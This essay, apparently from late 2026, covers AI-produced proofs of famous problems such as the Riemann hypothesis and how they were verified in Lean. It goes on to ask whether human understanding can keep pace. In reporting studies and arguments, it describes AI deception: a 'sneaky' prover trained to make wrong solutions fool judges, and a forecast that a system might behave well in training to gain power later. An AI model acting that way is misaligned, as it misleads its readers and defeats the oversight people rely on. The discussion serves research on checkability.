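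OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, according to the Hindustan Times article on OpenAI's approach. The first proves the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a question about how little area a thin needle can sweep out as it turns. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI says its proof covers any number of dimensions. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which puts a limit on how quickly any program can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. Computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true and had based many other conclusions on it.

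The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical foundation. The Millennium problem also asks for proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space. OpenAI did not release the 1,147-page proof and left the decision on releasing it to a committee of five physicists, who said they first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. Their caution is reasonable, but until the proof is released, other mathematicians cannot check it or learn from it.

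### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function assigns a value to almost every complex number and is zero at the negative even numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859, is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by at most a couple of trillion. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker statement, that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would allow an error roughly a billion times larger.

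Mathematicians did not expect a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis soon. About five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao suggested that one might come in perhaps 2050, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not prove it, though the attempt produced a smaller result.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had found a proof. He posted about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. His work built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That argument relies on polynomials that are zero several times at one point. For example, x² is zero twice at x = 0 because both x² and its derivative, 2x, are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so nobody could transfer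 the method directly.

Alpöge says he guided the work towards a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude proposed that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Claude also made many of the later advances, and Alpöge wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him.

In a footnote, the mathematician said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. He relied on the Lean code to settle any doubts.

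### Who checked the Riemann proof

Anyone could download the code, so nobody had to take the word of Anthropic, which had just floated on the stock market and had a strong interest in good news. On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a statement certifying the proof. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the verifiers checked the formulation of the problem, whether the code compiled, whether it proved the intended theorem, and whether the proof was valid.

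The formal statement of the hypothesis was unusually easy to trust. A project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already added it to Mathlib, so Alpöge and Claude could not have chosen a convenient definition. Two comparison tools confirmed that their theorem matched Mathlib's version.

To check the proof itself, the verifiers used Lean's official kernel and several independent programs. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verifiers also made cheating much harder by working from an exported copy that could not run malicious code hidden in the original files.

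Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran separate checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians hope to extend it to.

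In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No journal had published a complete readable account of the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, was excited by the result but found it slightly unsatisfying that AI had produced it. He also noted that nobody yet fully understood it.

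### How long it would take to read

Alpöge said in his note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 100 years to finish it.

On 23 November, he said the page count was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he finds large numbers extremely funny and hadn't expected people to take this one literally. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", although it compiled. The code is real, and the same calculation works for it. The table assumes 50 lines per page.

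| Version | Length | Pages | Time at ten pages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's code (20 November) | 17 million lines | 340,000 | 136 years |
| Anthropic's more readable code (25 November) | 300,000 lines | 6,000 | 2.4 years |
| Anthropic's compact code (25 November) | 76,000 lines | 1,520 | 7 months |
| Michael Rubinstein's unfinished account (22 November) | | 265 | 5 weeks |

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the later versions. Within five days of the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce the two shorter versions of the code, which prove the same theorems. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote his account in ordinary mathematical language with help from Claude and two other AI tools. Some intermediate results in his account still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow.

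AI is well suited to shortening proofs because a model can delete a section or try a simpler argument and immediately check in Lean whether the proof still works. There is no such test for clarity. The compact version has a quarter as many lines as the more readable one, but it may take longer to understand, since a proof can be shortened by cutting whatever shows the reader where the argument is going. Reading every line also doesn't guarantee understanding the idea, which specialists can often grasp without doing so.

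Alpöge expects the proof to become much simpler. He has long believed that the right proof should be fairly simple, and that many difficult steps suggest the current mathematical framework is incomplete, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*. If so, a better framework might shorten the proof far more than editing could. Nobody knows how long it would take to find such a framework, or whether a person would find it before an AI did.

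### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's foliations

Fifty years earlier, mathematicians had argued about a proof too long to check by hand. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any flat map. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent over 1,000 hours showing that none of these arrangements could appear in such a map. Since any set of counterexamples would include a smallest one, this proved that there were none.

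Later mathematicians reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a language similar to Lean. Both gave people much better reasons to trust the theorem. But the known proofs still depend on a computer going through hundreds of cases, and a person could not follow any of them by hand.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, discussed the episode in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and the computer's work did not help them, much more than from doubt that it was true. He argued that mathematicians make progress when they improve human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the job.

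Thurston also described how nearly everyone left a field after his early success in it. He had proved a series of major results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, a little like the pages of a book. Some mathematicians advised students to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning out" the problems. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers had given proofs without conveying the thinking behind them, which made it hard for others to join in. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas, and the field grew.

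### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They argued that AI companies want answers, whereas mathematicians want to understand and to pass that understanding on. They feared that a race to solve famous problems would damage the community that posed them, and they objected to rushed announcements and inadequate credit. More than 8,000 researchers eventually endorsed the declaration, though Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined to sign. *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) summarises the declaration and prints two replies.

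Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, told journalists that unchecked AI would "sterilise the field". Thurston's experience with foliations makes this plausible, since people left that subject even though the results were correct and a colleague had produced them. It also suggests the damage depends on how well the solver explains the work. The companies could release prompts, failed attempts and clear explanations along with their proofs. At a meeting in London on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

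Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that ideas of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than one person can absorb. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never digested. Nguyen expects them to treat verified machine proofs in the same way. He compares old methods of finding longitude with GPS, which lets people find their position without expertise.

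The comparison with GPS works when somebody needs only the result, as a sailor needs only the ship's position. But mathematicians often read a proof to find a method they can try on another problem. The classification also differs, because each part of it had a human author whom a confused reader could ask, as in Hardwig's physics paper. Alpöge could not yet explain some parts of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis when he released it.

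Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most. He complains that universities and journals have rewarded people for producing papers and results, so mathematicians can hardly object to machines being good at this. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to call for different rewards. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while its other limitations remain.

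That point has some support from the weeks after Alpöge's release, when AI tools helped shorten the proof and explain it. But Rubinstein was organising the explanation, and AI may be less useful to readers who cannot tell a good explanation from a fluent but mistaken one.

### What mathematicians can still use, check and understand

Mathematicians can use the new theorems without knowing why they are true. Much of number theory consists of results that hold if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge and Claude proved a version of the hypothesis, so results that need only that version no longer depend on an unproved assumption. One such result is a version of Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers. A computer needs about 950,000 trials to test a 300-digit number. If the number passes them all and the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, the number is certainly prime.

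The practical benefit is tiny in this case, since a few dozen random trials already make an error extremely unlikely. Mathematicians had mainly hoped for new methods. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Using such a method on other problems takes at least some understanding of it, and mathematicians are behind in understanding these proofs, although researchers have already built on OpenAI's results in one or two cases.

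Mathematicians can still check the Riemann proof, if running programs counts as checking. They can read the short formal statement themselves and compare the outputs of several independent kernels. They are behind on the October results that lack Lean proofs, which make up more than half of the 372, and must read those papers in the ordinary way. Mathematicians outside the committee cannot check the Yang–Mills proof because OpenAI has not published it.

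Human understanding is also behind, but there is no good evidence that the gap is permanent. Rubinstein had a partial account of the Riemann proof within two days. Some of the delay can last for decades, as the four-colour theorem shows, but that proof depends on a long list of cases. Early readers of the Riemann proof say it draws on a wide range of existing number theory, so specialists may recognise more of it.

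How fast new proofs arrive may be a bigger problem than how difficult any one of them is. Suppose a specialist needs six months to understand one solution well enough to teach it. Understanding all 372 solutions would then take 186 years of work, which a thousand mathematicians could finish in about ten weeks if their expertise matched the problems. If OpenAI published that many solutions every week, nearly 10,000 mathematicians would have to work on nothing else to keep up.

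## Why losing track would matter and what is being tried against it

If mathematicians fall behind on machine-made proofs, few people outside mathematics come to harm. Falling behind in biology or AI research could be dangerous, because people act on results in those fields whether or not anyone understands them.

### From unread results to harm

When people use results they cannot judge, an error can spread a long way before anyone notices it, because later work rests on earlier work. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 of its October proofs within days, about one for every twenty problems it had released. If one result in twenty is faulty and a later paper relies on ten results, the chance that all ten are sound is about 60 per cent.

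Adding a human checker doesn't reliably solve this. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, found that the least experienced readers' accuracy fell to about 20 per cent, so expertise gave some protection.

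Zenil, James Evans and their coauthors expect the problem to grow as AI systems take over the whole cycle of research, from forming a hypothesis and testing it with robots to judging the outcome and starting again. Such systems might find models that predict well but that people cannot interpret. Scientists would then trust a result because it works, without understanding it. In their paper, they call the stage at which AI-led discovery exceeds human comprehension an "epistemic singularity" and suggest it may arrive gradually. Zenil told Mint that scientists might become like archaeologists, trying to work out how the machines made their discoveries.

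This is a forecast, and its main example is doubtful. The paper claims that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen adopted AlphaZero's style without working out the reasons behind it. But when researchers taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, one grandmaster worked out the reason for a strange bishop move from the moves alone.

A second danger of speed is that new technologies arrive before institutions can assess them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.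 His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

People would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall than slow, and they think AI advisers could help people decide. They also expect slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, so regulators might get more warning of a dangerous organism than of dangerous software.

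The third danger is losing control of the AI systems themselves. Developers have corrected their models partly by having people review a model's behaviour and penalise what is bad. That works only while people can recognise bad behaviour. Forethought argues that this safeguard fails once AI systems surpass people's ability to judge them, and that a system with aims of its own might behave well during training to gain power later.

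Falling behind in AI research, unlike falling behind in number theory, would make it harder to predict how new AI models will behave, especially if models design their successors. Developers who could not follow a new model's design could still test its behaviour, but they would have less reason to expect the same behaviour outside the tests.

### What an experiment can vouch for

Reliable results are often worth having even when nobody can explain them. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846 without an agreed account of how they cause unconsciousness, and waiting for one would have been cruel. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (2026) gives the recent example of AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for human engineers to understand. Engineers can still build such a chip and measure whether it works.

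Experimental science has an advantage over mathematics here, because a measurement can confirm a prediction whatever reasoning produced it. Hindustan Times reports that many physicists care little whether anyone proves that Yang–Mills theory exists, because its predictions already match the data. Mathematicians cannot settle a question that way. For example, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has computed, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for some larger numbers.

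Unlike a proof, which covers every case in the theorem, an experiment covers only what the experimenters tried. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and in the late 1950s doctors began giving it to pregnant women for nausea. It injured more than 10,000 babies because nobody had tested whether it could harm them in the womb. Researchers need some understanding of a drug to know which harms to look for.

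Understanding also helps people judge whether a prediction will hold in new conditions. A model that has learned only which things occur together may fail when conditions change. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) discuss whether AI is turning science from a search for causes into a search for correlations. They warn against blind trust and favour combining machine learning with simulations based on physical insight.

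Some predictions are too dangerous to test. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Human immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria. The scientists reached this conclusion by reasoning from known biology, years before anyone could build such an organism. If an AI system proposed an equally dangerous organism for reasons nobody could follow, people might discover the danger only by making it.

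### Formalising the old mathematics

In mathematics, AI has begun to restore people's ability to check results. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard launched a community project to write the proof in Lean. Mathematicians expected the project to take years.

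Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run to 7 to 17 August 2026, and the company announced it in early September. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a shared platform with a map of which theorems depended on which. They could use the map to choose what to prove next, and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. The final proof contains 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

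Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by 9 November, Anthropic's researchers could do the same job in 30 hours, about nine times as fast. A start-up called Axiom Math had by then formalised the classification of finite simple groups. Two years earlier, a member of the Lean community had thought it "hopeless" to get people to do this, because the proof is so long. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. This suggests that human referees missed many small mistakes over the decades but were right about the theorem.

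Formalisation can also settle doubts about a particular proof. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the corrected argument, which grew to more than 500 pages, had passed a formal check by 10 November 2026. Formalisation is also getting cheaper. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise an older version of the theorem that covers only sufficiently large odd numbers. If outsiders can afford to check proofs this way, they will depend less on the companies' assurances.

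The method still needs people to check that the formal definitions are right. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers and powers, so it is easier to state correctly than the classification of finite simple groups, which also needs exact definitions of 26 exceptional groups.

Even a perfect formalisation only lets people check a proof, not understand it. Buzzard praised the Fermat result but said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had known since 1995 why the theorem was true, but if a machine proved a new theorem, they might know only that it was true. Anthropic itself does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can read. A proof checker like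 Lean also could not verify a theory of ageing, because a computer cannot derive how cells behave from a few axioms.

### Training models to be checkable

Where formalisation is impossible, people need arguments in ordinary language that a reader less capable than the writer can check. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write such arguments, using school mathematics problems with known answers (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*).

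The training pits a strong model, the prover, against a weaker one, the verifier. The prover tries to convince the verifier with a correct solution in its helpful role and with a wrong one in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds until it can tell them apart, the prover trains against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the prover and rejecting any wrong solution, which would require the prover to argue in a way that even the weaker model could check.

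Like the verifier, human judges working under time pressure became better at assessing the helpful prover's solutions over the course of training. But they became worse at assessing the sneaky prover's, so the training also made that prover better at deceiving people.

It also made the model less accurate. The checkable model solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to get the right answer. A company competing on accuracy would have little reason to accept that loss.

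Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work. One model, the solver, learns only to find the right answer. Another, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form and must keep the solver's answer. In their test, the solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right by itself and 56.9 per cent after translation. A single model trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3 per cent. (Kim and Lee note that this model had no space to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.)

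The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. Their method also requires only that the translator keep the solver's answer, so the translated argument may differ from the one the solver used, much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code. This is acceptable for a reader who only wants to check the answer, but a serious limitation for one who wants to know how the AI system reached it.

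Researchers do not agree on how to measure readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some studies ask people whether they can follow a model's reasoning, while others use a strong AI model as the judge. An argument can read well at every point and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in, so a strong judge may not notice the gap.

Both experiments also used problems whose answers the researchers already knew, because the training depends on telling right solutions from wrong ones. In frontier research, often nobody knows the answers. Kirchner and his coauthors list training with few or no known answers as future work.

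### Asking AI to explain

People can check an argument without understanding why it works, so some researchers now use AI to write explanations. Within days, mathematicians had used AI to help produce a shorter version of the Riemann proof and a partial account in ordinary language. It is harder to tell how much readers learn from such accounts.

Students can learn a lot from AI when the material is already well understood. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But their teachers had designed the lessons and given the AI worked solutions, which no teacher has yet written for research at the frontier.

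Mathematicians and physicists have so far had to do much of the work of explaining what their computers find. The Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby worked with DeepMind on a link between two areas of topology, the study of shapes that can be stretched and bent. He told Live Science (*AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*) that the AI "doesn't tell you what that connection is", and his team had to spend a long time working it out. Their first version of the conjecture was wrong because it left out a quantity the AI had picked up, which they had dismissed as noise. Physicists who use computers to design quantum experiments also usually need weeks to understand why a new design works.

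Sometimes the solution is simple enough for an expert to enjoy at once. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had spent several weeks on an open problem when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in early 2026. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote of his joy at learning that his conjecture had "a nice solution". His weeks of work had prepared him to appreciate it, but a reader without that preparation could find the same explanation convincing and learn little from it. The experiment with grandmasters avoided this problem by giving them new puzzles instead of asking whether they felt they understood.

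A fluent explanation may also be wrong. The sneaky prover shows that a model can learn to make mistakes harder to spot, and a model trained to please its readers might learn this without anyone intending it. In mathematics, authors could reduce this risk by linking each step of the explanation to the matching part of a Lean proof, though readers would still have to judge whether the links were right.

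### Keeping people trained

Someone has to be able to recognise a bad explanation, and people usually learn to do this by solving problems themselves. Terence Tao has described how a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days. Mint reports that Tao was relieved she had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future of his discipline.

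An earlier episode in the same field shows what could be lost. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, soon reduced this figure to 600 with a different method. The method proved far more useful than the number and helped make his career. If a company had announced an even smaller figure a week earlier, Maynard might have had much less reason to finish or publish his work.

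Experiments on learning support part of Tao's worry. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with different kinds of help. An ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but on a later exam without it, the students who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than those who never had. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

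Adults learning a professional skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code, though these groups were very small.

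Experts may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study does not prove that AI was the cause.

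These studies lasted from a single session to several months, whereas a mathematician trains for years, but they suggest that a tool's design matters. A university could give students AI that offers hints, and examine them without it. It would be harder to give them a reason to spend three years on a problem that a company might solve in an afternoon. Chess and Go players still train hard because they compete only with other people. But mathematical journals have no separate category for human proofs, and creating one would require a way to detect hidden AI use.

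Knowledge can also disappear when the people who have it retire or die. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of mathematicians who were then part way through rewriting the proof of the classification of finite simple groups by hand. They wanted a clearer proof while some of the few specialists who understood the original were still working. Axiom's Lean code lets later mathematicians be sure of the theorem even after those specialists have died, but it does much less to preserve what the specialists could have explained to a student.

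### Slowing down

If people need time to catch up, one response is to give machines less freedom in some fields, an approach Zenil and colleagues call graded autonomy. AI systems would work almost alone where experiments are quick and the risks are low, as in the search for new materials, while people would keep a larger role in medicine and the social sciences. Zenil said in an interview for King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) that scientists may have to choose between keeping to discoveries they can understand and letting machines go further.

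In their paper, the time for a mixed research cycle is the human's time plus the machine's time plus the time they spend coordinating. If each had to do the whole job, the mixed cycle would always be the slowest. It can save time only if each does part of the work and they need little coordination. Human involvement therefore adds the most time when results are hard to explain, which is also when it matters most, so a competitive laboratory would be tempted to drop it in those cases.

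Companies can also delay releasing results, as OpenAI has done with the Yang–Mills proof while a committee of physicists vets it. A small group of reviewers similarly found the gap in Wiles's proof before he published it, but they could question Wiles, who understood his argument and could repair it.

Mathematicians who met in London in October objected to the secrecy, Hindustan Times reports. They said it makes needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. Delaying publication also doesn't help outsiders catch up. A company that wanted to give them time could publish each result promptly and produce new ones more slowly.

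Another proposal is to slow development. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators might notice problems that a company had missed or preferred to ignore, but their presence alone does not slow development. They would also need to understand the systems they were evaluating.

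The other two steps depend on rivals. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Companies that already lead might also welcome limits that hold back smaller competitors.

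Amodei himself has argued that AI could bring decades of medical progress within a few years. If he is right, slowing all AI research would also delay treatments for people who are ill now. Limiting only AI systems that improve other AI systems would directly delay fewer treatments, but better medical AI may depend on those systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing for an intelligence explosion before it happens, for example by bringing AI tools into government and setting up institutions that prevent extreme concentrations of power. They argue that people cannot leave all of this to later AI systems, because some of the dangers may arrive before anyone can trust an AI system with the job.
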